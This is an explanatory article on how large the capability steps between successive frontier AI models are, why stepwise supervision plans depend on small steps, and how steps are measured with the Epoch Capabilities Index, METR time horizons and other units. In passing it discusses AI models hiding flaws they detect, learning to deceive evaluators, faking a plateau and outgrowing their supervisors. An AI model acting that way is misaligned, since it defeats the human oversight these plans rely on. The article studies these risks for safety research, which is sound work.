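# How large are the capability steps between successive frontier AI models?

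## What is a model generation, and why does the size of a step matter for supervision?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given date. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few other companies build these models and replace them every few months, usually with models that can do some things their predecessors could not. A step is the difference in capability between a model and its successor. The successor can be the same company's next model or, if we compare all companies' models, the next one to become the best. These two kinds of step often differ in size because companies overtake each other.

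Several plans for keeping advanced AI safe depend on the capability steps between successive models staying small. People already struggle to check some of what AI models produce, and they will struggle more as the models improve. So in these plans, models that people already trust help them supervise the next, slightly stronger model, which then helps them supervise the one after. We can call these plans stepwise supervision.

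### How companies make a new model

Work starts with pretraining, in which a company trains a neural network on an enormous amount of text to predict, piece by piece, what comes next. To predict well, the network has to learn a lot from the text, including facts, languages, programming and some patterns of reasoning. Engineers track progress with the pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts. Jan Leike, then co-head of a safety team at OpenAI, said in *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023) that the big runs usually take a few months.

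A pretrained model continues text, which may not be what a user asks for. Companies train models to follow requests partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts, something scores them, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the scores come from people who compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. OpenAI used this method to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), the extra training used less than 2% as much computation as pretraining GPT-3, plus about 20,000 hours of human feedback, and people preferred the result to a pretrained model a hundred times larger.

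Reasoning models, beginning with OpenAI's o1 in September 2024, take reinforcement learning further. Developers train these models to work through a problem at length before answering, largely on problems where a computer can check the result. In January 2026, Leike (2026) wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that pretraining had kept improving, and that reinforcement learning had become far more important and was still expanding.

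Version numbers track all this only loosely. A generation is a group of models that share a major version or a new pretrained base, and it usually contains several releases. But a company picks its own numbers, and it can make a large change without pretraining anything new, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT. OpenAI also gave its first reasoning models names outside the GPT sequence altogether. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 on May 22, 2025, Sonnet 4.5 on September 29 and Opus 4.5 on November 24, so one major number covered three rounds of releases in six months. Behavior changed a good deal within that number: in the automated audits that Leike describes, each round came out noticeably better aligned than the one before. (Aligned, in this field, means that a model reliably tries to do what its developers and users intend.)

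The inputs are often secret too. OpenAI has not published how much computation it used for GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and outside estimates put the increase at roughly tenfold. A name like "GPT-5" therefore doesn't show how big a step is, and finding out requires measuring what the models can do.

### The chain

Reinforcement learning from human feedback works only while people can tell a good answer from a bad one. Leike explained in an interview with Rob Wiblin (2023) for the 80,000 Hours podcast that this training teaches a system to avoid the kinds of mistakes that people would find. If people miss a class of mistakes, training does not discourage it and may even reward answers that hide it well.

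Stepwise supervision tries to keep the judges up to standard. Call the model that people already trust model n. The chain then runs like this:

1. People and model n together score the work of model n+1 while it trains.
2. They check model n+1 with tests that they kept out of its training, so that it cannot simply have learned to pass them.
3. If model n+1 passes, it joins the people as an assistant, and together they supervise model n+2.

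The plan rests on the claim that judging work is easier than producing it. For example, confirming a bug that an assistant has pointed out is much easier than finding every bug in a large program. In an OpenAI study, people who were given machine-written criticisms of summaries found 50% more flaws on average, and the improvement held even when other people had written the summaries to be plausible but wrong.

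An assistant could notice a flaw and not mention it. Leike told Filan how researchers could test for this. They plant a flaw in a piece of work and train one copy of the model to tell the flawed version from the original, which shows whether the model can recognize the problem. They then ask the ordinary assistant to criticize the work and see how often it mentions the flaw. A wide difference between the two rates means that the model can detect problems that the assistant doesn't report to the human judge. The test is appealing because it doesn't need an expert who already knows all the right answers, though someone still has to confirm that the planted change made the work worse.

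In the 2010s, Paul Christiano, an early OpenAI researcher, proposed a plan like this called iterated distillation and amplification. A person breaks a hard question into parts, hands the parts to copies of the current model and combines the answers. That team is slow but more capable than the model alone. Developers then train a new model to reproduce the team's answers directly, and the person forms a stronger team with copies of the new model. The steps are small by design, since each model learns its abilities from its supervisors. Today's frontier models get most of their abilities from pretraining and from automatically scored practice, so their supervisors do not control how far the next model's abilities exceed their own.

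OpenAI's versions deal with models of that modern kind. The main technique in its 2022 post was recursive reward modeling, in which each assistant helps people evaluate a system on tasks too hard for them to judge alone. The post also describes a larger ambition, for AI systems to gradually take over alignment research and work with people to ensure their successors are better aligned. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) narrowed this to a first target, a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, which OpenAI would then run on vast amounts of computation to "iteratively align superintelligence". The company wanted to train this researcher, validate it, and stress-test the whole process by deliberately building misaligned models and checking whether its methods detected them. It gave the project a fifth of the computation it had secured by then and a deadline of four years.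 According to the explainer *What is superalignment?*, OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after its co-leaders, Leike and Ilya Sutskever, and others had left.

In 2023, Wiblin paraphrased Leike's plan as working on aligning GPT-5, then using GPT-5 to help align GPT-6, then using both to help align GPT-7. Leike agreed, and added that the first automated researcher would not align a superintelligence but would "just align GPT-N+1", with people looking at all of the results. He also conceded that it is always hard for a dumber system to align a smarter one, and that a really large difference between them makes the task look daunting. The hope is to avoid ever having to cross such a large difference in a single step.

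### What a large step does to the chain

If model n+1 is far more capable than model n, the scoring of its work suffers first, and bad scores do active harm because model n+1 learns from them. Leike told Filan about preliminary experiments in which people who could not program used AI assistance to look for problems in code. They "didn't even know how to ask the right questions." Judging work may be easier than producing it, but only for a judge who understands a fair part of it. Later experiments have measured how much is lost when weak models train stronger ones.

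A large step also weakens the checks in step 2, because people design them around what they know of model n. If model n could not write a convincing false research result, nobody has had practice catching one, and the first model that can write one may already do it well. With a smaller step, an intermediate model would have tried and failed where people could see it.

If people wrongly trust model n+1, its errors can affect how model n+2 is judged, because people use n+1 to help judge work that is harder for them to judge on their own. OpenAI acknowledged in 2022 that AI assistance could amplify even subtle flaws in the assistant. Many small undetected errors could also make this chain of supervision fail even if no step is large, so small steps are necessary for the plan but far from sufficient.

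OpenAI acknowledged this dependence, warning that after major discontinuities most lessons from models like InstructGPT might not be directly useful, though it expected the transition to more advanced AI to be "somewhat continuous". In 2026 Leike, by then at Anthropic, was more confident. He expected the automated alignment researcher to arrive through incremental improvements to existing models, which would let safeguards change along with them. This is the judgment of someone who sees the models up close and has long been committed to the plan. In the same essay, he calls aligning systems whose actions people no longer understand an unsolved problem.

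### Approximate continuity

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) gives the most careful statement of what such plans need. It assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that general AI capabilities rise fairly smoothly and predictably with computation, research effort and data, without large jumps relative to those inputs. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means a system that matches or beats at least 99% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks.) If the assumption holds, developers can extrapolate trends, prepare for the next few rounds of scaling and correct their methods as they go. They do not yet need a method that would work on an arbitrarily powerful system.

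The assumption concerns inputs and makes no promise about the calendar. Shah and colleagues take seriously the possibility that AI systems will automate AI research, and they use a standard growth model to show what could follow:

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta A^{-\beta} I^{\lambda}$$

A is the efficiency of AI software and I is the research effort that goes into improving it. θ is a constant, β describes how much harder new ideas become to find as old ones pile up, and λ describes how well extra research effort pays off. Now let AI do all of the research on a fixed stock of computers, c. Research effort becomes cA, and the equation turns into

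$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta c^{\lambda} A^{1+\lambda-\beta}$$

If λ is larger than β, progress feeds on itself and growth becomes faster than exponential. The estimates the paper collects don't settle whether this would happen. The ratio λ/β is estimated at 0.83 for computer chess, with a standard error of 0.15, while the median estimates for several other fields are above 1, but not statistically significantly. If growth did become faster than exponential, a graph of capability against time could look almost vertical, while a graph of capability against research effort could still be smooth because effort would be growing explosively too. A sharp enough acceleration relative to the inputs would count as a jump.

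Some surprises are tolerable. Shah and colleagues accept sudden improvements that meet three conditions:

1. **Not too large.** A model does not go in one jump from being unable to do a task to doing it reliably. The harms that worry the authors most require complex plans, and complex plans need reliable performance.
2. **Not too frequent.** Surprises are rare enough that developers can afford to deal with each one. Emergency efforts are expensive and do not work as a standing strategy.
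3. **Not too general.** The improvement stays within a narrow ability. A model that suddenly excels at one thing is probably still held back by the others that a real task requires.

These conditions let us test the assumption against the record of actual releases. But stepwise supervision also requires inputs to grow gradually from one model to the next. If a company trained its next model with a thousand times the computation of the last, the new model could sit exactly on the predicted curve and still be far more capable than its supervisors. Shah and colleagues mention gradual inputs when they introduce the assumption, and they observe that new models rarely use ten times the training computation of existing ones.

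One argument for continuity comes from the history of other technologies. Searches have found some leaps worth more than a century of earlier progress on at least one measure, but not many. (Discontinuities are usually expressed this way. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) similarly describes a sudden shift equivalent to many years of prior progress.) Another argument is that when thousands of researchers work on a problem, it splits into many smaller ones, so a breakthrough on one leaves the rest as bottlenecks or averages out among many other contributions. Within AI, scores that combine many tests have risen fairly predictably with scale, even though particular abilities sometimes appear abruptly. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) takes a similar but more guarded position. It concludes that sudden large and broad improvements in algorithms are rare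 but "cannot be ruled out", and that the evidence is thin because conceptual breakthroughs are too infrequent to extrapolate from.

Most of the AI evidence that Shah and colleagues cite comes from studies of scaling up training while other methods stay fixed. They acknowledge that this could hide larger jumps from better ways of using or fine-tuning a model. If outsiders found such a method, models already in public use could suddenly gain abilities that no developer had tested, without a new release. Shah and colleagues also think it possible, but unlikely, that a radically different training technique will suddenly beat the current baseline. Their paper appeared in April 2025, seven months after o1, so the expansion of reinforcement learning is a fair test of their assumption that progress is gradual, using evidence they mostly did not have.

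### The case against trusting the curves

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and his colleague Nate Soares expect that people will be able to draw some smooth curves after the fact, according to a comment on Kulveit (2022), *Continuity Assumptions*. They doubt that those curves will be the ones with the most practical impact, or that anyone could pick out the right ones beforehand. For example, pretraining loss might fall as predicted while the ability to deceive an evaluator goes from useless to excellent between two models.

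Yudkowsky's reasons for expecting jumps date back to 2008 and include single insights that lead to many others and AI systems that improve the process of building AI. Shah and colleagues agree that such feedback could drastically speed up progress in calendar time, but not that it would produce jumps relative to inputs. Soares describes a "sharp left turn", where a system's capabilities begin to generalize very widely and its alignment does not keep up, so many of its earlier alignment properties seem likely to break. If that is right, success with models 1 to n is weak evidence about model n+1, and the chain fails at the step that matters most.

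Smooth progress on published benchmarks cannot refute this view, since its holders never said that those benchmarks would jump. This makes the view hard to test, though it could still be right. For stepwise supervision, at least, we can say in advance that one of the dimensions that matter is how often model n+1 can produce bad work that people and model n together would accept.

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, argues in the same essay that much of the wider disagreement about AI safety stems from intuitions about continuity, which single pieces of evidence rarely change. Kulveit leans toward continuity, which implies that there will be intermediate systems, such as models that have begun to deceive but are still bad at it. Developers who watch for these early attempts then get more than one try at alignment, and passing alignment from each system to its successor is possible, at least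 in principle.

Commenters question how much continuity helps. One imagines a new training algorithm that takes a system from nothing to a preschooler's level in one day and to superintelligence the next. That progress is technically continuous, but the continuity doesn't seem to help anyone. Another commenter replies that a developer with good monitoring could still stop partway, and a third objects that a misaligned system might fake a plateau. A further comment argues that the practical difference is reaction time, and that once change is too fast for people to notice and respond, rapid continuous progress is as bad as a sudden jump. Thresholds are also a problem at any speed, because even a slight gain in ability matters enormously if it lets today's model carry out a catastrophic plan that yesterday's could not.

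Kulveit himself warns that "continuity does not imply safety". Even if developers align each system almost perfectly in a series of small steps, people could still end up powerless in a world they no longer understand.

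## How can the size of a step be measured?

People who argue about whether AI progress is continuous often have different measures in mind, and the same step can look tiny on one and enormous on another. Researchers commonly use seven measures, several of them closely related: percentage points, log-odds, Elo ratings, composite indices, time horizons, pretraining loss and months ahead of a trend.

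### Scores and odds

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule. The simplest way to measure a step is to subtract the old model's percentage score from the new one's. This works reasonably well in the middle of the range but fails at both ends. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) gives the example of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI's first GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on it, though GPT-2 was much better. At the other end, o1 and o3 would both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, a 2019 test of common sense. The usable range is also often narrower than 0% to 100%, because blind guessing earns 25% on a test with four options per question, and mistakes in an answer key can hold a perfect model below 100%.

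Points also differ in value along the way. A model that goes from 95% to 98% has gained only 3 points, but it now fails 2 times in 100 instead of 5. For someone who has to catch its failures, that is a big change. Log-odds make such changes visible. If p is the success rate, then

$$\text{log-odds}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

At a 50% success rate, the odds of success are 1 to 1, and their natural logarithm is 0. At 73% the odds are 2.7 to 1, which gives 1.0. At 95% they are 19 to 1, which gives 2.94, and at 98% they are 49 to 1, which gives 3.89. So the 23-point rise from 50% to 73% and the 3-point rise from 95% to 98% are each about one unit. A full unit multiplies the odds by about 2.7, whatever the starting success rate.

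Steps measured in log-odds are noisier when scores are near 0% or 100%. On a benchmark of 200 questions, going from 50% to 73% takes 46 more correct answers, while going from 95% to 98% takes six, though each is a step of about one unit. A handful of wrong entries in the answer key could create or hide the whole step from 95% to 98%.

Elo ratings, which come from chess, rest on the same arithmetic. If players A and B have ratings S_A and S_B, and there are no draws, then

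$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+10^{(S_B-S_A)/400}}$$

On the Elo scale, a lead of 100 points means a 64% chance of winning, a lead of 400 means odds of 10 to 1, and one unit of log-odds equals about 174 points. Websites such as LMArena rate AI models on this scale by showing people two answers and counting each vote as a game. The scale has no maximum, since better models keep being added as opponents.

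However, an Elo gap measures how reliably one player beats another, which can be very different from how much better that player is. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, imagines that Alice is 10% more productive than Bob. An employer who can detect differences of 1% will hire Alice almost every time. An employer who notices only differences of 50% will choose her just slightly more often than Bob. Alice's rating as a job candidate is therefore far above Bob's with the first employer and barely above it with the second, though her productivity is the same. Voters who ask easy questions resemble the second employer, because two strong models will both answer well.

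### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Most benchmarks become too easy within months or a few years, so no single one can compare all the models from GPT-4 to the present. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, therefore combines dozens of benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The idea comes from educational testing. If students take different exams, but many pairs of exams have some students in common, a statistician can work out the difficulty of the exams and the ability of the students together.

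Ho and colleagues, a team from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, do this with the formula

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is the benchmark's slope. The function σ converts log-odds into a percentage. Under the formula, each extra unit of capability adds α_b to a model's log-odds on benchmark b. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%.

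Epoch AI's *Methodology* shows the effect of slope by comparing two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. When a model's capability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. This ten-point increase raises the log-odds by about 0.8 on WeirdML and 2.1 on ARC-AGI.

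Nobody observes capabilities, difficulties or slopes directly. The analysts estimate them from the scores as follows:

1. They collect results. The 2025 paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and left out any model with three scores or fewer. Epoch AI now requires at least four scores between 10% and 90%, since scores at the extremes carry little information.
2. They search for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together come closest to reproducing all of the scores. The paper minimized the squared errors. Epoch AI has since moved to a Bayesian method, which gives a range of plausible values for each number, and it publishes the average along with a 90% interval.
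3. They fix the scale. If we added 7 to every capability and every difficulty, the predictions would not change, and the same goes for doubling them all and halving the slopes. Somebody has to choose a zero and a unit. The paper set WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1, which put GPT-5 at about 2.6. Epoch AI instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150.

Those two anchor models have no uncertainty by construction, and the interval around any other model describes its position relative to them. The calculation uses neither release dates nor training computation, so if the scores of successive record holders fall on a straight line over time, that trend was not built into the formula.

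Published scores shift whenever Epoch AI re-estimates the index, even for models that nobody has retested. Every new result changes the estimated difficulty and slope of its benchmark, which affects the score of every model tested on that benchmark. Estimates for the newest benchmarks are the least stable because few models do well on them yet, and Ho and colleagues suspect that their method exaggerates the difficulty of such tests. Scores also shift because of the anchors, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, which Epoch AI always places 20 points apart. If new data widened the underlying gap between them by a tenth, all other gaps would shrink by about 9%, though no model had changed. To measure a step in ECI points, we should therefore take both scores from the same edition of the index.

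The index also combines many abilities into one number. Claude models do better than it predicts on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, a vision benchmark in which models identify where a photograph was taken. A large step in an ability that few benchmarks cover would hardly change the index. To look for signs that companies tune their models to famous benchmarks, Ho and colleagues made separate capability estimates using benchmarks whose results companies advertise and benchmarks they ignore. The estimates from the advertised benchmarks were 0.12 units higher on the paper's scale, which is two or three months of typical progress, but the difference was not statistically significant.

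### Time horizons

An ECI point means nothing outside the index. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses a more familiar unit, human working time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its staff first pay professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. Each AI model then tries every task six times. Finally, METR fits a curve to each model's successes and failures:

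$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)\big)$$

Here t is the task length, β is the steepness of the curve, and h is the time horizon, which is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) puts the average β at roughly 0.6. With that β, the curve gives a model with a two-hour horizon an 80% chance of success on a 24-minute task, 65% on a one-hour task, 50% on a two-hour task and 35% on a four-hour task. If the next model's horizon is four hours, its log-odds of success are 0.6 higher on every task in the set.

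This is nearly the same formula as Epoch AI's, but METR measures difficulty by timing people, whereas Epoch AI infers it from the models' scores. The two approaches agree fairly well. Ho and colleagues could predict the logarithm of a model's horizon from its capability score with an R² of 0.85, and Epoch AI's *FAQ* equates a doubling of the horizon with about 5 ECI points as of the index's launch. The ECI appears to rise in a steady straight line and time horizons in a steep curve mostly because the ECI is plotted on a logarithmic scale and horizons are plotted in hours.

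A two-hour horizon means that a model is expected to succeed about half the time at tasks that take human professionals two hours. It doesn't mean that the model can work alone for two hours, and models usually finish much faster than people do. It also doesn't mean that the model can replace an employee for two hours, because METR's professionals start each task without prior context, as a new hire would, and the tasks are tidier than most real work. Success also varies between tasks of similar length, so the model may be reliable at some two-hour tasks. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

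Equal multiples of the horizon may not be equally hard to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The longest horizons are also hard to measure, because METR has few very long tasks. In May 2026 it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had.

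### Pretraining loss

One way to measure a step without using tasks is to compare the models' pretraining loss. During pretraining, a model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. The loss is the average, over many pieces, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 2.0 gives a perplexity of 7.4, so the model is as uncertain on average as if it were choosing among 7.4 equally likely continuations. A loss of 1.9 gives a perplexity of 6.7.

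Loss is precise and, unlike a benchmark score, doesn't reach a ceiling after a year or two. But comparing two models' losses requires testing both on the same text and correcting for any difference in how they split it into tokens, and companies rarely publish enough information to do this. Loss also doesn't measure improvements made after pretraining. If a company turns an existing pretrained model into a reasoning model, the model's abilities may improve greatly while its pretraining loss stays the same.

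Even for pretraining, it is unclear how much more capable a model becomes when its prediction error falls by 0.1. Lewis compares prediction error to human reaction time. Psychologists can measure reaction time in real units, but it correlates weakly with intelligence, and someone who reacts twice as fast is not twice as clever.

A related approach measures a step by the extra computation that would have produced it with no change in method. In three families of Meta's LLaMA models, each trained by a single recipe at several sizes, Ho and colleagues found that ten times the computation added an average of about 0.39 units on their capability scale. The frontier was gaining 0.55 units a year, so a tenfold increase was worth around eight months of frontier progress. This measure fits Google DeepMind's assumption of approximate continuity, which concerns jumps relative to inputs. The estimates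 are rough. The same calculation implies that better methods reduce the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of about 6 each year, but the plausible range is 1 to 50.

### Months ahead of trend

All of these units leave open what counts as a large step. One answer is to compare it with the pace of earlier progress. AI Impacts, a project that researches the future of AI, did this for the history of technology. In AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which its researchers kept updating until 2020, a discontinuity is progress far above what extrapolation would have led people to expect, measured by how many years early it came:

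$$\text{years early} = \frac{y_{\text{new}} - y_{\text{old}}}{r} - \Delta t$$

The size of a discontinuity in years is the improvement since the last data point divided by the earlier rate of progress per year (r), minus the number of years that have passed (Δt). Suppose a quantity was 600 five years ago, had been growing by 2 a year, and is now 800. The increase of 200 equals 100 years of earlier progress but took 5 years, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity moderate if it is at least 10 years, large if it is at least 100, and robust if it clearly breaks with a well-established trend.

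Its researchers examined 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the span of bridges to the price of books. Twenty trends had at least one jump equal to ten or more years of earlier progress. Twelve, or 32%, had a jump that was both large and robust, and ten events account for all of those jumps. Nuclear weapons, for example, raised the energy released per weight of explosive by some 7,000 years of earlier progress. The researchers looked for technologies that people suspected of jumping, so they regard these figures as a loose upper bound for technology in general. On average, 1.4% of new data points were large, robust jumps.

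The two trends from AI itself contained no jump of even ten years. One was the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018. The other was the error rate in an image-recognition contest that a neural network called AlexNet won in 2012, a result many people remember as a revolution.

This is only partly reassuring, because a ten-year threshold suits slow technologies. At 0.55 units a year, ten years of frontier progress is 5.5 units, more than five times the gap of about 1.05 units between GPT-4 and GPT-5. A single release would have to make a jump that large before AI Impacts called it even a moderate discontinuity. Stepwise supervision could fail at a far smaller jump, so for frontier models it makes more sense to measure steps in months of progress.

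A step can be large even if it lands on the trend, because distance from the trend mainly shows whether the step could have been predicted. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* points out that if nothing happens for a hundred years and then a century's worth of progress arrives at once, its formula for measuring discontinuities gives zero. Similarly, a company that released nothing for two years and then caught up with the trend would show no discontinuity, though its new model would be two years of progress ahead of its previous one.

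The result depends on which curve the analyst extends. For the Royal Navy's largest ships between 1637 and 1876, linear and exponential curves give eleven discontinuities of ten years or more in one measure of size and six in another. A hyperbolic curve, which steepens faster than an exponential, gives none.

The measured size of a step also depends on which models the analyst includes. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses four versions of its data: only models that set a record on release, only the main numbered releases of three companies, the best score available on each day, and the record scores with straight lines drawn between them. The last version prevents a run of frequent releases from looking like faster progress. Apparent changes of pace need this kind of care, because when Ho and colleagues simulated progress that never sped up, their detection method still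 reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average.

### Does capability have a scale at all?

Lewis argues that none of these measurements can show how big a step is. To call one step twice as large as another, we need an interval scale, on which one unit means the same amount everywhere. On the Celsius scale, for example, going from 10 to 20 degrees raises the temperature by the same amount as going from 20 to 30. Lewis thinks AI capability has no such scale.

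The argument depends on a link between a score and what the test measures, such as skill at answering mathematics questions, and another between that skill and what people care about, such as being good at mathematics. If both links are weak, a higher score is still evidence of a better model, but the gap between scores isn't a reliable measure of how much better it is. If one pupil gets 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test and another gets 4, the first is probably better at mathematics, but it doesn't follow that the first is 50% better.

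In Lewis's view, the ECI has this problem too, because its intervals come from the choice of σ. Epoch AI assumes that every benchmark follows that same S-shaped curve, shifted and stretched. On a single benchmark, going from 27% to 50% then counts as one unit of log-odds and going from 50% to 88% counts as two, but the data don't require this choice of scale. Ho and colleagues found that a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fitted just as well as the S-curve, with an R² of 0.868 against 0.864. Without the assumption of a common shape, the scores establish only the order of the models.

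Benchmarks also change along with the models, because people design new tests to separate the current ones. Lewis estimates that tests released since 2024 separate similar models about 1.5 times as sharply as older tests. This improvement in the tests could in principle produce a bend in the curve that looks like faster progress.

Lewis argues against taking time horizons literally. METR had put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 293 minutes and that of its successor, Opus 4.6, at 719. If capability were proportional to the horizon, that one update would have been a bigger advance than everything in the history of AI up to Opus 4.5. Lewis suggests that horizons grow exponentially because the time a person needs for a task rises exponentially with how hard the task is for that person. Steady gains in a model's ability would then show up as repeated doublings of its horizon.

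Epoch AI, by contrast, holds that a gain of 10 points on its own index should in theory be equally "impressive" anywhere on the scale. The one obvious test of this counts against it. Ho and colleagues put the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 at about 0.6 units and the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 at about 1.0, but many people found the first more impressive. They offer two plausible explanations: the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 may have made that step seem less impressive, and their data on early models are thin. Still, nothing outside their model can settle which step was really bigger, and Lewis seems to be right about claims of this kind.

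He concedes that the order of models is mostly trustworthy and that a different S-curve wouldn't change the broad picture much. He also grants that people can rank gaps that differ greatly in size. The gap in democracy between the United States and North Korea is plainly larger than the one between Iceland and the United States, though nobody can put a number on either. Similarly, we can say that one step between models was much larger than another without claiming that it was 2.4 times as large.

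Lewis considers economic figures the least bad alternative because people at least care about money for its own sake. But extrapolating from these figures can give implausible results. A commenter on the essay notes that if the trend in Anthropic's revenue continued, the company would earn as much as the rest of the world economy in about three years.

### Comparisons that need less

We can measure a step against a trend even if the capability scale doesn't have equal intervals. Suppose a new model arrives in March and the old trend would have reached its level in June. The model is three months early. Stretching or squeezing the scale doesn't change this as long as higher scores stay higher, because the old trend still reaches that level in June.

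The measured size of a step depends on how the analyst extends the trend beyond the data. Suppose the time horizon doubled from half an hour to an hour over four months, and a model with a horizon of four hours appears four months later. If the trend is one of doubling, the model is four months early. If the trend is a straight line in hours, it is 20 months early. Past data can help analysts choose between the two. When METR compared possible curves in 2025, an exponential curve fitted its time horizons much better than a straight line did. Analysts disagree less about small steps, because any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough distance.

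Many measurement errors also have little effect on trends. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. A systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error that affects all models equally moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope. Tests that change as the models improve are a more serious problem, because they can distort the trend whichever axis is used. The best remedy is to compare measurements that different people built from different tasks, though even these can share a flaw if their harder tasks all became important in the same year.

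The question is more concrete for a supervisor and the model it supervises. The supervised model produces flawed work, and the supervisor either catches the flaw or accepts the work. This is a contest, and Lewis accepts that Elo ratings work well for contests, because being good at a game is almost the same as winning it. Researchers can report how often the supervisor wins without defining capability, and can plot that rate against the gap in ECI points or in doublings of the time horizon. Using a different scale would change the shape of the curve but not how often the supervisor missed a flaw.

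## How large have the steps been on benchmarks?

Since GPT-4 came out in March 2023, 17 other models have set a new record on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The table below lists them in order, using Epoch AI's scores as of September 1, 2026. Each step is the difference from the previous record, calculated from unrounded scores. Claude models are Anthropic's, Gemini models are Google's and the rest are OpenAI's.

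| Record holder | Release | ECI | 90% interval | Step | Weeks at the top |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Mar 14, 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 | – | 50 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Feb 29, 2024 | 126.5 | 122.1–128.9 | 0.3 | 6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Apr 9, 2024 | 127.6 | 123.0–128.8 | 1.1 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | May 13, 2024 | 128.8 | 124.2–130.7 | 1.2 | 5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Jun 20, 2024 | 130.0 | fixed | 1.2 | 12 |
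| o1-mini | Sep 12, 2024 | 136.6 | 133.0–138.0 | 6.6 | 14 |
| o1 | Dec 17, 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 | 6.0 | 15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Mar 31, 2025 | 144.6 | 142.6–147.3 | 2.0 | 2 |
| o3 | Apr 16, 2025 | 147.1 | 145.3–148.5 | 2.4 | 8 |
| o3-pro | Jun 10, 2025 | 147.5 | 146.0–151.3 | 0.5 | 8 |
| GPT-5 | Aug 7, 2025 | 150.0 | fixed | 2.5 | 9 |
| GPT-5 Pro | Oct 7, 2025 | 150.3 | 148.9–152.5 | 0.3 | 6 |
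| Gemini 3 Pro | Nov 18, 2025 | 153.1 | 151.3–155.1 | 2.8 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Dec 11, 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 | 2.0 | 8 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Feb 5, 2026 | 156.2 | 153.7–159.7 | 1.2 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Mar 5, 2026 | 158.6 | 156.1–161.2 | 2.3 | 7 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | Apr 23, 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 | 3.2 | 7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Jun 9, 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 | 0.8 | still first on Sep 1 |

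New editions of the index can even reverse the order of two models. In Epoch AI's December 2025 edition, Gemini 3 Pro was 2.0 points ahead of GPT-5.2. By September 2026, GPT-5.2 was 0.3 points ahead.

The 17 steps add up to 36 points, and more than a third of that came from o1-mini and o1, OpenAI's first reasoning models. No other step exceeds 3.2 points, and the median is 2.0. Since o1, eight of the eleven steps have been between 1 and 3.2 points, and the other three have been under 1 point.

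For a model that gets about half the problems right, a step of two points raises the expected score from 48% to 52% on WeirdML and from 45% to 55% on ARC-AGI. The two benchmarks are equally difficult, but ARC-AGI has the steeper slope, as we saw earlier.

Most of these steps are also smaller than the uncertainty about them. Only o1-mini and o1 have intervals that lie wholly above those of the models they overtook. If the new model's interval need only lie above the old model's central score, o3, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro also pass, and the other 12 fail. This check is crude because models take many of the same tests, so the errors in their scores may be related. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) introduced a method that compares two models directly. The rise of about 20 points from o1 to Claude Fable 5 is beyond serious doubt, but Fable 5's lead of 0.8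 points over GPT-5.5 Pro could easily be zero.

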